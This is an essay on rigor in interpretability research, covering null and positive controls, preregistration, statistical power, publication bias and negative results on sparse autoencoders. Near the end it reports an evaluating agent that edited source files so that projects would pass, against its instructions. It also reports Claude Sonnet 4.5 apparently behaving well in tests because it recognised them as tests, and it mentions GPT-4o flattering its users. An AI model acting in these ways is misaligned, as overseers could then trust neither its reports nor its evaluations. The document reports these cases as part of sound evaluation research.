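| A few parts of the network carry most of the effect | Those parts matter for any fluent text | Random parts of the same kind from the same layers |
| Copying activations from the answer run into the explanation run changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | The same copy from a run with a different cue |
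| A direction recovers which option the cue named | The information is present but unused | Edits along a direction fitted to scrambled labels, and along a random one |

The first method worked well on the answer run. In an earlier experiment with a different cue, 24 of 476 parts recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random parts did. On the explanation run, this ratio was 2.42 at first, but on a separate set of questions it was 1.85, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set beforehand.

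The second method seemed to find a large effect. Copying activations from the answer run moved the explanation by 0.194 on the scale above. But copying them from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189. We can split these two effects, $\Delta_X$ and $\Delta_{X'}$, into a general part and a part that depends on the cue:

$$\text{general} = \frac{\Delta_X + \Delta_{X'}}{2} \approx 0.19, \qquad \text{specific} = \frac{\Delta_{X'} - \Delta_X}{2} \approx -0.003$$

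Almost all of the effect was therefore general. Eftekharizadeth traced it to an alignment mistake that had placed activations for the cue's tokens on unrelated words. After a correction, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017 (95% interval: −0.041 to 0.022).

### Scrambling the labels

Only the third method reached the final test. For each question, Eftekharizadeh subtracted the activations under one cue from those under the other, then combined the differences to estimate a vector for each option letter. The direction from X to X′ is the difference between their vectors.

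On questions not used to fit them, these vectors explained most of the variance in the differences between cues ($R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.97, and 0.95 in Llama-3.2-3B). Erasing the activation's component along the direction then moved the explanation 0.28% as far as changing the cue in the prompt did. This effect was tiny but probably not due to chance, since its 95% interval ran from 0.22% to 0.35%. It was also clearly larger than the effect of a random direction drawn to match the spread of the model's activations.

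Eftekharizadeh added a second null by randomly relabelling the options in each training question, fitting directions by the same procedure, and erasing those instead. Directions made this way carry no information about which option the cue named, yet erasing them reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Without this null, many researchers would have reported that the explanation uses the cue.

The two nulls gave different results because they remove different things. The random direction is unrelated to the cue, while the scrambled one is still a combination of real differences between prompts with different cues, so it probably keeps much of what those differences have in common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing the network with a randomised copy, which would instead test whether the result depends on training.

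The scrambled direction reproduced only part of the effect, 0.0019 on average, which leaves 0.0009 that may be specific to the cue. This remainder was distinguishable from zero in two of three repetitions with new scrambles. But the evidence failed the rule fixed beforehand, which required the scrambled direction's share of the effect to be below 50% even at the upper end of its 95% interval.

Larger edits do not explain why the scrambled null did so well. Erasing a direction removes the part of the activation that lies along it, so the size of the edit varies from one direction to another. Eftekharizadeh measured the edits and found that the scrambled ones were typically 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real ones. The random direction's edits were about 1.9 times the size of the real ones, which makes that comparison less clean. Scrambling also created three to four times as many distinct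 pairs of options in the training data, so the scrambled null removed a little more than the identity of the cue.

The other two models failed earlier. Erasing the direction had no detectable effect in either Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B, swapping the component along the direction had about 0.01% of the effect of changing the prompt.

### A partial pass

Eftekharizadeh later ran the same test on a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Erasing the direction again had no clear effect. Replacing the direction's component with its value from the X′ run had a clear effect of 0.00047, and the scrambled direction reproduced only 16–23% of that effect. This result met the rule in all three repetitions.

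The theory may also have passed because the real edits were larger, roughly three times as large as the scrambled ones and twelve times as large as the random ones. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, a scrambled edit of equal size would have reproduced about half of the effect, which is too much for the theory to pass the test.

The other explanation is that the assumption about the cue is false. The expert agrees with the answer the model has to explain when the cue names X, but disagrees when it names X′. The model might be responding to this disagreement rather than to the option named. Comparing two cues that name different wrong options, neither of which is the answer the model has to explain, would remove this problem.

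Eftekharizadeh reported the pass along with both explanations for it and did not change the rule. A new test with equal edits and better-matched cues could then show whether the pass means anything.

### Choosing before looking

The rule is credible because Eftekharizadeh fixed it before seeing the final data. There are usually many other defensible ways to run such a test. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists the choices in studying indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, including seven objectives for finding the circuit, seven kinds of ablation, four metrics and three thresholds. Together with a few other choices, these give 18,480 combinations. A researcher who tried many of them and reported only the best would have the same problem as one who ran 600 correlations and published the strongest ten.

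To prevent this, Eftekharizadeh divided the 2,116 questions into three groups:

- **Development (202 questions).** Here it was permissible to change the method. The first version used one direction for all options, which failed because the cue can name any of up to seven options and a single direction cannot encode that many. The version with a vector for each option replaced it.
- **Selection (298 questions).** This group served as a trial run of the finished method.
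- **Test (1,616 questions).** The final samples came from this group. The software refused to repeat a completed run.

Eftekharizadeh also used the development data to choose which layer to edit, picking the one where the vectors best recovered the cue, without looking at whether editing it changed the explanation. Picking the layer with the largest effect and then reporting that effect would have made a positive result much more likely by chance.

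The results for Llama-3.2-1B show why the separate test data matter. Erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the selection data, with a 95% interval entirely above zero, but the estimate on the test data was −0.0006, with an interval that included zero.

Fixing choices early can also lock in bad ones. The planned primary measure was the text of the explanation, but such small edits rarely changed which word was most likely. In one run on Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 measurements were exactly zero. Eftekharizadeh kept calling this measure primary but reported that it could not answer the question, and drew conclusions only from the probabilities. The rule for choosing the layer also had a weakness. It picked layers 2 and 3, where a cue that has just appeared in the prompt is easiest to read, but the model may use the cue elsewhere.

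### Why a failed control does not refute the mechanism

Eftekharizadeh deliberately made the rules for interpreting the results asymmetric. Evidence that passes its control supports the claim only if the comparison was fair and the edit changed the right variable. If the evidence fails its control, the claim is not established, but this never shows that the explanation does not use the cue.

This is right, because the test edited only one direction at one token. The cue was still in the prompt, where later parts of the network could read it. The network might also encode the cue in a form that no single direction captures.

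In the study, the cue seems to have some influence on the explanation. In Qwen3-1.7B, changing the cue in the prompt shifted the probabilities for the explanation's next token by a small KL divergence of 0.074. This influence may come from the expert's disagreement rather than from the option named. Edits along the recovered directions accounted for at most 0.28% of the corresponding shift in any model, so they may have missed the route by which the cue acts.

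The failed controls therefore show that recovering the cue from a direction and getting an effect by editing that direction are not enough to conclude that the explanation uses the cue, although it may still do so.

### What it takes to refute the mechanism itself

A failed edit cannot refute the claim that the explanation uses the cue somewhere, because a defender can always suggest another place. A refutable version would specify the place and a minimum effect, for example that at least 10% of the cue's influence on the next token passes through the recovered direction at the last token of the question. The interval for Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.22% to 0.35%, would contradict that claim if the erasure works as intended.

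A *positive control* checks this last assumption by applying the method where the mechanism is known to be present. For example, a researcher could ask the model which option the expert named, since a correct answer has to depend on the cue. If erasing the direction at the same token left that answer unchanged, the erasure would be little evidence that explanations ignore the cue. Eftekharizadeh's only positive control of this kind was for the first method, with a different cue. For the third method, the study checked that a much larger edit could change the text, but not that the edits it used could detect a cue the model relies on.

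*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a positive control that exposed a useless measurement. The study tested whether a language model's direction for refusing a request lies among its directions for moral content. A low score would suggest that it does not. But at the token just before the model's reply, moral directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47 when tested against the other moral directions, while 5% of random directions scored above 0.557. A low score for refusal at that token would therefore not have been evidence that it lies outside the moral directions. The activations there vary along so few dimensions that almost any direction overlaps with any group of others.

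An experiment needs a positive control even if its test rejects every null. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled sparse-autoencoder items by the next token that their activity most strongly predicted. Its labelling test rejected all 16 null features. Of the items that passed, 45% harmed predictions of their own token more than other predictions when ablated, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The labels carry real information, but the other 55% may be wrong, or the ablation test may be too weak to confirm correct labels. A positive control is needed to distinguish these two explanations.

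A refutation also needs enough *power*, which is the probability that the test detects the effect if it exists. Suppose a theory implies that an edit raises some score by at least 0.2 on average, and that the effect varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 1. With $n$ sentences, an effect of size $\delta$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the power at the usual threshold of 0.05 is about

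$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma} - 1.96\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Now suppose that the researchers measure an average effect of only 0.01.

| Sentences | Power to detect an effect of 0.2 | 95% interval around the measured 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% | −0.27 to 0.29 |
| 263 | 90% | −0.11 to 0.13 |

With 50 sentences, the test would miss a real effect of 0.2 about 71% of the time, and the interval contains both 0 and 0.2, so the result hardly counts against the theory. With 263 sentences, the interval excludes 0.2, so the result contradicts the theory if the auxiliary assumptions hold. For a result to contradict the theory, its interval has to exclude the smallest effect the theory allows, so a result that is merely "not significant" is not enough.

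Researchers should do this calculation before the final test and allow for data they will have to discard. Eftekharizadeh needed 154 usable questions for Qwen3-1.7B, but 12.5% of questions had been unusable in development. The test therefore required $154/0.875 = 176$ questions, which Eftekharizadeh rounded up to 200.

### Four bars set in advance

In the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (May 2026) set four numerical thresholds that an explanation of a small transformer had to meet. The transformer has about 104,000 parameters, reads strings of three kinds of brackets, and reports, among other things, how deeply they are nested. McCann tested the explanation on the network it came from and on four others trained on the same task.

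| What has to match | Bar | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three pass, one scores 0.00019 |
| Weights (largest mean squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Effects of patching (correlation with prediction) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Effects of ablation (correlation with prediction) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

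Without a fixed limit, it would have been easy to call a divergence of 0.000174 a close match. McCann reported that it was too high, at 1.74 times the first limit, and traced most of the error to the network's uncertainty between neighbouring depths.

The other three passes on the original network are worthless as evidence, as McCann says. The explanation consisted of that network's own weights, rewritten and labelled, so the weights had to match. The predicted effects came from integrated gradients, which under McCann's procedure must equal the measured effects apart from rounding. The original plan specified a gradient method that took less computation, but McCann replaced it because its predictions correlated with the measurements at only −0.63 to 0.59. A plan has to fix both the threshold and the measurement, because McCann kept the threshold at 0.99 but switched to a measurement that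 could not fail.

The tests on other networks could fail, and most did. For those networks, the last two rows count as one result, because McCann used the same measurement for both. These failures refute the claim that the explanation, in its original coordinates, also describes the other networks. Because of them, McCann proposed that such networks do the same calculation in rotated coordinates. As that hypothesis implies, a sparse autoencoder trained on one network failed on another, but worked almost as well as on the first once McCann rotated the second network's activations to match.

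McCann calls a change to the training the only deviation from the original plan, but also reports changing the prediction method, the source of the explanation and the number of test samples. Readers can see this discrepancy only because McCann disclosed each change somewhere in the text.

### Does preregistration get in the way?

*Preregistration* means recording the hypothesis, the analysis and the decision rule, with a date, before seeing the data. Its benefit is clearest when the result is surprising. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) predicted that a geometric property would be stronger among a sparse autoencoder's active features in the language model Gemma, and found the reverse. The researchers had fixed every choice beforehand, so they could not have chosen the analysis to get that result. *Explanation Multiplicity* went further and drafted two abstracts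 in advance, one for each possible outcome.

Many researchers object that a fixed plan hampers exploration. In a small example from *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), researchers rebuilding part of another group's software found an overlap between its training and test data, a discovery that no plan would have included.

Separate development and test data answer most of this objection. Researchers can try anything they like on the development data, and the plan binds them only when they open the test data. They can also report exploration alongside planned tests if they label it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) marks each of its analyses in one of four ways:

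- **Pre-registered:** the thresholds were frozen before the run.
- **Rule before running:** the researchers thought of the analysis later, but wrote down how to read its result before seeing it.
- **Exploratory:** the code contained a decision rule before the data arrived, but there was no frozen plan.
- **Pilot:** a run to help design a later test, with no decision rule.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* similarly added the outcomes to its plan without changing the rules, and listed the analyses that weren't in the plan.

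The held-out data must match the scope of the claim. New questions can test a finding about Llama-3.2-3B, but a claim about language models in general needs held-out models. If researchers keep a preregistered plan only in their own records, nobody else can be sure that they didn't run the experiment before writing the plan. A public timestamp proves when the plan existed, and an independent group could hold the test data so that the researchers can't look at it early.

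When the final test fails, researchers may well think of a better idea, which they should test on new data. They also need to report the failure, because readers who see only the successful test cannot correct for the ones that failed.

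## Why publish results that refute a proposed mechanism?

*Publication bias* is the tendency to publish positive results more often than negative ones. It can fill a literature with false claims even if the researchers were honest in every published experiment.

Suppose researchers propose 100 mechanisms, of which 20 are true. Their tests pass 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones.

| | True mechanisms | False mechanisms | Share that are true |
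|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Passed one test | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Failed that test | 4 | 64 | 6% |
| Passed a second, independent test | 12.8 | 3.2 | 80% |

If only the passes reach print, half of the published mechanisms are false. One independent retest of each raises the true share of the survivors to 80%, at the cost of about three true mechanisms that fail by bad luck. Each pass multiplies the odds that a mechanism is true by the same factor:

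$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{false})} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4$$

The odds therefore go from 1 to 4, to even, to 4 to 1.

In this example the unpublished results are more reliable than the published ones, since 64 of the 68 failures are correct. Leaving failures unpublished also distorts the record when several teams test the same mechanism. If five teams independently test a false mechanism, the chance that it passes at least one test is $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$. If it passes only one and only that result is published, a reader would think the mechanism as likely true as false. A reader who also saw the four failures would put the probability that it is true at about 0.4%, because each failure divides the odds by four.

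The retest must not repeat the first test's mistake. Heap and colleagues found that automatic descriptions of a dictionary's items can score about as well on a random network as on a trained one, so a second high score on another model would not rule out the false claims.

### The hope behind sparse autoencoders

Research on sparse autoencoders is a good example of what happens when a field publishes its negative results. Researchers hoped that the items in an autoencoder's dictionary would be the units the model actually computes with. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale the method to larger models and to do more basic science on it.

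One early doubter had predicted, with probabilities, what Anthropic's next paper on the method would achieve, and then scored the paper in *EIS XIII* (2024). An achievement predicted with probability $p$ earned $1 - p$ points if it happened and $-p$ if it did not, so a paper that did exactly as well as expected would score zero. This one scored −0.74, meaning it achieved 0.74 fewer of the listed things than predicted. The shortfall is small and depends on what the critic chose to list, but few people in the field make numerical predictions beforehand.

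In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) stated a testable version of the hope that sparse autoencoders find a *canonical* set of units. Such a set is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its units breaks down into smaller ones. If autoencoders do find one, a large enough dictionary should converge on it.

To test completeness, they moved items from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An item carried new information if adding it helped the smaller dictionary reproduce the activations, and duplicated something already there if adding it made the reproduction worse. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, from 768 to 98,304 items, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Items whose direction resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reproduction. Of the 1,536 items in one dictionary, 657 had no close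 counterpart among the 768 in the next smaller dictionary. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and on text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's.

So small dictionaries are incomplete, but larger ones seem to contain items that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary of six items can describe a blue square with two active items, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can give every combination its own item, so it needs only one active item. Training penalises active items, so it favours the larger dictionary even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

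Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It had 2,304 items and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a direction for Albert Einstein into items for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of these parts, a language model picked the right original direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

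The evidence on completeness is the stronger of the two. Einstein's direction might resemble those for scientists and Germans merely because the network gives related things similar directions, and the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions. The study also covers just two models and no very large dictionaries. Still, the original hope seems unlikely to be right in its simple form, because adding items kept supplying missing information while also producing items that look like mixtures. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise people to choose a dictionary size that suits their task.

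The argument about units continues in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026), which proposes a framework of atomic units and reports that dictionaries contain hidden redundancy and items with several meanings.

### A tool that lost to simpler tools

A dictionary could be useful without being canonical. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries are useful by training probes on their items instead of on raw activations. If the items are close to the concepts the model uses, a probe that needs only a few items should have an advantage, especially when training data are scarce or bad.

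They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, and worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the sparse autoencoder latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a linear probe on them. They compared this probe with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

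Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a practitioner would do better with autoencoder probes among the available methods. Their imagined practitioner tries every method, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and evaluates it on test data. This avoids comparing the best of many autoencoder probes with one baseline, which would have favoured the autoencoders.

| Conditions | Result of using autoencoder probes |
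|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | The practitioner picks them for 14 of 113 tasks and does slightly worse overall |
| 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| One class makes up 5% to 95% of the data | No average improvement |
| Up to half the labels are wrong | No improvement over logistic regression |
| Test data of a different kind | Often worse than logistic regression |

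The last two rows compare the methods directly, because validation data would have been misleading there.

They then looked for the cause of the last failure. In one task, a single item detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (it scored 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing). When they translated the test sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Removing irrelevant items from the probe helped only a little, so the main problem was that the relevant item detected the English words rather than the idea of a living room.

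Several positive findings also disappeared once the baselines improved. An earlier study at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that read every token of a text, where Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they let their own autoencoder probes read every token, these beat the baselines on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. But the baselines were still reading only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that could also choose where to look, the autoencoders' share fell to 8.7%. (These percentages fit 9, 1 and 4 tasks out of 46, although the paper speaks of 60, so the drop may come from as few as five tasks.)

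Something similar happened with faulty datasets. An item that responded to ungrammatical sentences revealed that a well-known collection of sentences had many wrong labels, but logistic regression turned out to reveal this too. The item was still considerably more accurate than the other probes on the mislabelled sentences.

### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team that had set out to scale the method a year earlier, published a negative result on a task that matters for safety. The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with a jailbreak.

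The training set had 4,046 prompts. Another 3,850 prompts came from other sources and included jailbreaks absent from training, as well as harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters. A detector that had only learned what the training prompts looked like would do badly on this second set.

An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single dictionary item could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 items fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

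The team suspected that the comparison was unfair because its dictionaries had not been trained on the model's side of conversations. Further training on chats closed only about half of the gap. The team also ran an ordinary linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on the number of items. This probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the dictionary had lost information about harmful intent.

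The result does not show why the linear probe did better. Smith and colleagues accept that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. If so, the dictionary correctly omitted one, and the probe had found a useful mixture of many concepts. Either way, the linear probe is better for catching harmful requests.

They decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, and suggested that the field as a whole had invested too much in it. They based this partly on other groups' work, where there were reported failures at removing knowledge from models and at steering them, and where the successes with clear baselines were mostly on rather artificial tasks. They still kept autoencoders as a tool. Using them, they had found that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for instance in ending with a bracket. They corrected this before the comparison,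 which probably helped the linear probe.

### Was it a fair test?

The best criticism came from the interpretability researcher Sam Marks, in an exchange he posted in the comments. He thought that even a perfect dictionary might not have won the comparison. The experiment tested the hypothesis that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the concepts are.

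This seems logically right to me, though it defends only part of the original claim. A failure at probing is direct evidence about whether to use the items for probing, but weak evidence about whether they are the model's units, because predicting that the model's units would probe well requires Marks's extra assumption. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, replied that a small gap would not have bothered him, but such a large one suggested the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts.

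Another commenter objected that the task relied on a human definition of "harmful". If the model uses a slightly different concept, a perfect dictionary will contain the model's concept, but a probe trained on human labels will learn the human one. The commenter suggested predicting something about the model itself, such as whether it will refuse, which would better test the claim about units.

Marks also described an application that he considers fairer. A classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies has learned to rely on gender. A researcher reads the descriptions of the items the classifier uses and switches off those about gender, without needing data labelled by gender. This worked, but deleting gendered words from the text was later found to do well too, so the success was less impressive than it had seemed. Marks accepted this and still thinks the approach could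 work on harder cases, where no such shortcut exists.

By December 2025 the dispute had narrowed. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, said that autoencoders are "actually pretty great" when researchers want hypotheses about a model they do not yet understand, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The first claim still needs a comparison with methods that never look inside the model, because a participant in the earlier exchange pointed out that it was unclear whether autoencoders suggest better hypotheses than those methods do.

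People still use sparse autoencoders to change models' behaviour. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, published by the research group EleutherAI, reports that strengthening the features behind refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but worse at a range of ordinary tasks, including on safe inputs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* sensibly argues that a promising idea for a better kind of autoencoder is worth pursuing, but is no reason to think that the current ones work well.

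### Making refutations easier to find

Someone who had read only the autoencoder papers from 2023 and early 2024 would have a very different view of the method from someone who had also read the later results. Those corrections were easy to find because the method was famous, but corrections to less famous claims are often posted in forum comments or on chat servers.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose a public platform where papers stay open to review indefinitely. Anyone could attach a replication, a failed replication or a counterexample too small for its own paper. Contributors would build a visible record of this work, as programmers do on GitHub. When a criticism kept recurring, users would debate whether to make it a guideline.

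The most original part of the proposal is to record which claims depend on which. If an assumption proved false, the platform would mark every claim that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. For example, a paper that explains a behaviour as a circuit of dictionary items may depend on those items being units of the model. Its readers would want to know about the results of Leask and colleagues, which cast doubt on that assumption. A mistaken refutation would spread just as fast, so the platform would have to let people challenge refutations too.

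Lan and colleagues admit that such a platform needs active users and that they have not yet gathered any. Some of what they want already exists on a smaller scale. They mention a journal for negative results and Second Look Research, a group that aims to produce open replications of interpretability and AI safety work. Google DeepMind's team has for some time published collections of short notes, including negative results, that do not meet its own standard for a paper.

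### Agents that rerun the experiments

Checking a paper properly means running its code, which reviewers rarely have time to do. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents built to do this for interpretability research. The agents check whether the conclusions follow from the results, rerun the code, try to replicate the work without seeing the original report, and test whether the findings hold on a new model or new data.

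Bai and colleagues tried it on 30 projects. Other AI agents produced 20 of them, half by repeating published studies and half by investigating open questions. The other ten were human researchers' code repositories. Three of the paper's authors checked the same projects with the same checklist, with one author per project.

The humans found 87 failures, and the agents caught 67 of them and reported 51 more. Without the ability to read or run the code, the agents agreed with the humans far less often. Some of the problems were serious:

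- A report on indirect object identification said that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit. The circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which means that it slightly favoured the wrong name.
- Another report claimed to have found the parts that matter for unanswerable questions. Removing them did only 0.73 times as much harm as removing random parts.
- A third gave a correlation of 0.66. The replication got 0.72, because the original had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it.

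The first two are failed tests that the reports presented as successes, so someone who read only the text would have counted them as support.

The overall failure rates are less serious than they look. At least one reproducibility check failed in 93% of projects, and at least one coherence check failed in 80%. But some of these checks cover problems such as missing software packages and repetitive code, which have no bearing on whether a mechanism is real. The agents also ran every check three times and recorded a failure if any run failed. A sound project with a 10% chance of wrongly failing a check in each independent run would therefore fail that check 27% of the time. Agents also wrote two thirds of the projects, so the rates are weak evidence about published papers.

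Evaluating agents also need to be checked. In early trials, one sometimes edited the source files to make a project pass, despite instructions not to, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files.

### When a negative result deserves belief

Publishing every failure would create a different problem if the experiments were weak. If the test of the 100 mechanisms detected only 30% of the true ones, it would fail 14 true mechanisms along with 64 false ones. Of the mechanisms that failed, 18% would be true, compared with 20% of all the mechanisms before the test. Such a failure is almost no evidence against a mechanism, but readers may take it for a refutation and drop a good idea.

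A replication can also fail because it was badly executed. Many of the failures MechEvalAgent found began with a model that would not load or an array of the wrong shape. Sometimes the original result and the failed replication are both right. Kantamneni and colleagues could not reproduce the small advantage Anthropic had reported for autoencoders, but they also couldn't obtain the single dataset Anthropic had used. Autoencoders did win on a few of their own tasks, and Anthropic's dataset may have resembled those.

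The experiment on harmful intent shows how to make a negative result informative. The task was one on which supporters of the method had expected it to do well, and the linear probe's near-perfect score proved that the information was available in the activations. The team then improved the dictionary to give it a better chance, and the test on the reconstruction helped to locate the failure. A bare report that "autoencoders did not help" would have left all of these questions open. Researchers who publish a negative result should also release the code and data, since the quickest way to find out whether bad execution is to blame is to let the method's supporters try to fix it. (Even a careful failure may refute only the evidence for a mechanism and not the mechanism, as with Eftekharizadeh's failed controls.)

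Lan and colleagues point out that checking other people's results takes time away from writing new papers and brings little prestige. The autoencoder case is a partial exception. Leading machine learning conferences accepted the papers by Leask, by Kantamneni and by Heap and their colleagues, and the forum LessWrong featured the Google DeepMind post partly because it reported negative results. But these studies challenged one of the field's most popular methods. A student who shows that a little-known circuit fails on new prompts can't expect the same attention, and most refutations will be of that kind.

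### Do repeated failures count against the whole field?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think that the record is bad enough to cut back on the research. They list five disappointments:

- **Feature visualisation.** Computed images of what a neuron responds to were often too strange to interpret.
- **Saliency maps.** Some barely changed when the network's weights became random.
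- **Single neurons in BERT.** A neuron that seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset seemed to have a different one on another.
- **A circuit in Chinchilla,** a model with 70 billion parameters. It took months to find and worked less well after a slight change to the format of the question.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** A simple baseline beat them at detecting harmful intent.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the aim itself is unrealistic. A large model takes up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, someone could presumably have built a far smaller model. Any short explanation must therefore leave out many unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They would rather study patterns spread across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules.

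The list of failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If only one new method in five works, the chance that five in a row fail is $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$, so a field that makes steady progress would often produce such a run. Hendrycks and Hiscott also picked these five to make a case, so they are not a random sample. The summary of saliency maps leaves out the methods that passed the same test, such as the plain gradient. Estimating a success rate would require a list of methods drawn up before anyone knew their results.

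The argument from size is better, but it applies mainly to explanations of a whole model. Explaining how a model picks a name in one type of sentence doesn't require compressing terabytes. The argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to certify that a model contains no deception anywhere, because they can't leave out the unusual cases.

Potts (2025) argues for judging the field claim by claim in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which was written three months later but not as a direct reply. He disputes the claim that networks are too complex to understand, arguing that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up on a harder task. He also disputes the claim that interpretability never improves models, citing examples such as the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for another type of language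 model.

Potts largely agrees with the critics on safety. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the flattery to a circuit. Potts says that he still can't point to a success story, and that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mostly on adversarial testing for now while investing in interpretability for the long term.

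His approach suits the evidence better than a verdict on the whole field, because the failures had different causes. A saliency map that doesn't depend on the weights has little in common with a dictionary that loses information about harmful intent. But Potts makes the same mistake as Hendrycks and Hiscott when he ends with a list of fields that were once dismissed, such as number theory and neural networks. The list leaves out dismissed fields that never came to anything, which is a form of publication bias.

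### Judging methods by what they can do

Nanda's team has responded to the failures by changing what counts as success. It used to ask whether a method was progressing toward a complete and readable account of a model. Nanda says this gave so little feedback that he didn't learn much from the first half of 2024. The team now chooses a *proxy task*, something researchers can measure on today's models that resembles what they will eventually need. People may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a task that would show whether they have found anything.

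In his main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in tests for misaligned behaviour, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. Researchers at Anthropic took the activations on a prompt about being tested, subtracted those on a prompt about talking to a real user, and removed the resulting direction while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could measure its behaviour again without needing a detailed account of the mechanism.

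Failure on a proxy task is hard to explain away, because a method either beats the baseline or doesn't. But the choice of task matters a great deal, and Marks complained that researchers had picked tasks where interpretability had little chance of helping. Lan and colleagues add that researchers also need to define what it means for a method to work, because one that steers a model well on one benchmark may fail in practice.

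An explanation can also be useful without being true. Subtracting the direction might remove the model's belief that it is being tested, or it might leave the belief in place but weaken its effect on the behaviour that the tests measure. The difference may not matter for the immediate purpose, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know whether the model still recognised tests in other situations. They would need to find a prediction on which the two explanations differ, such as whether the model can still say that it is being tested when asked.
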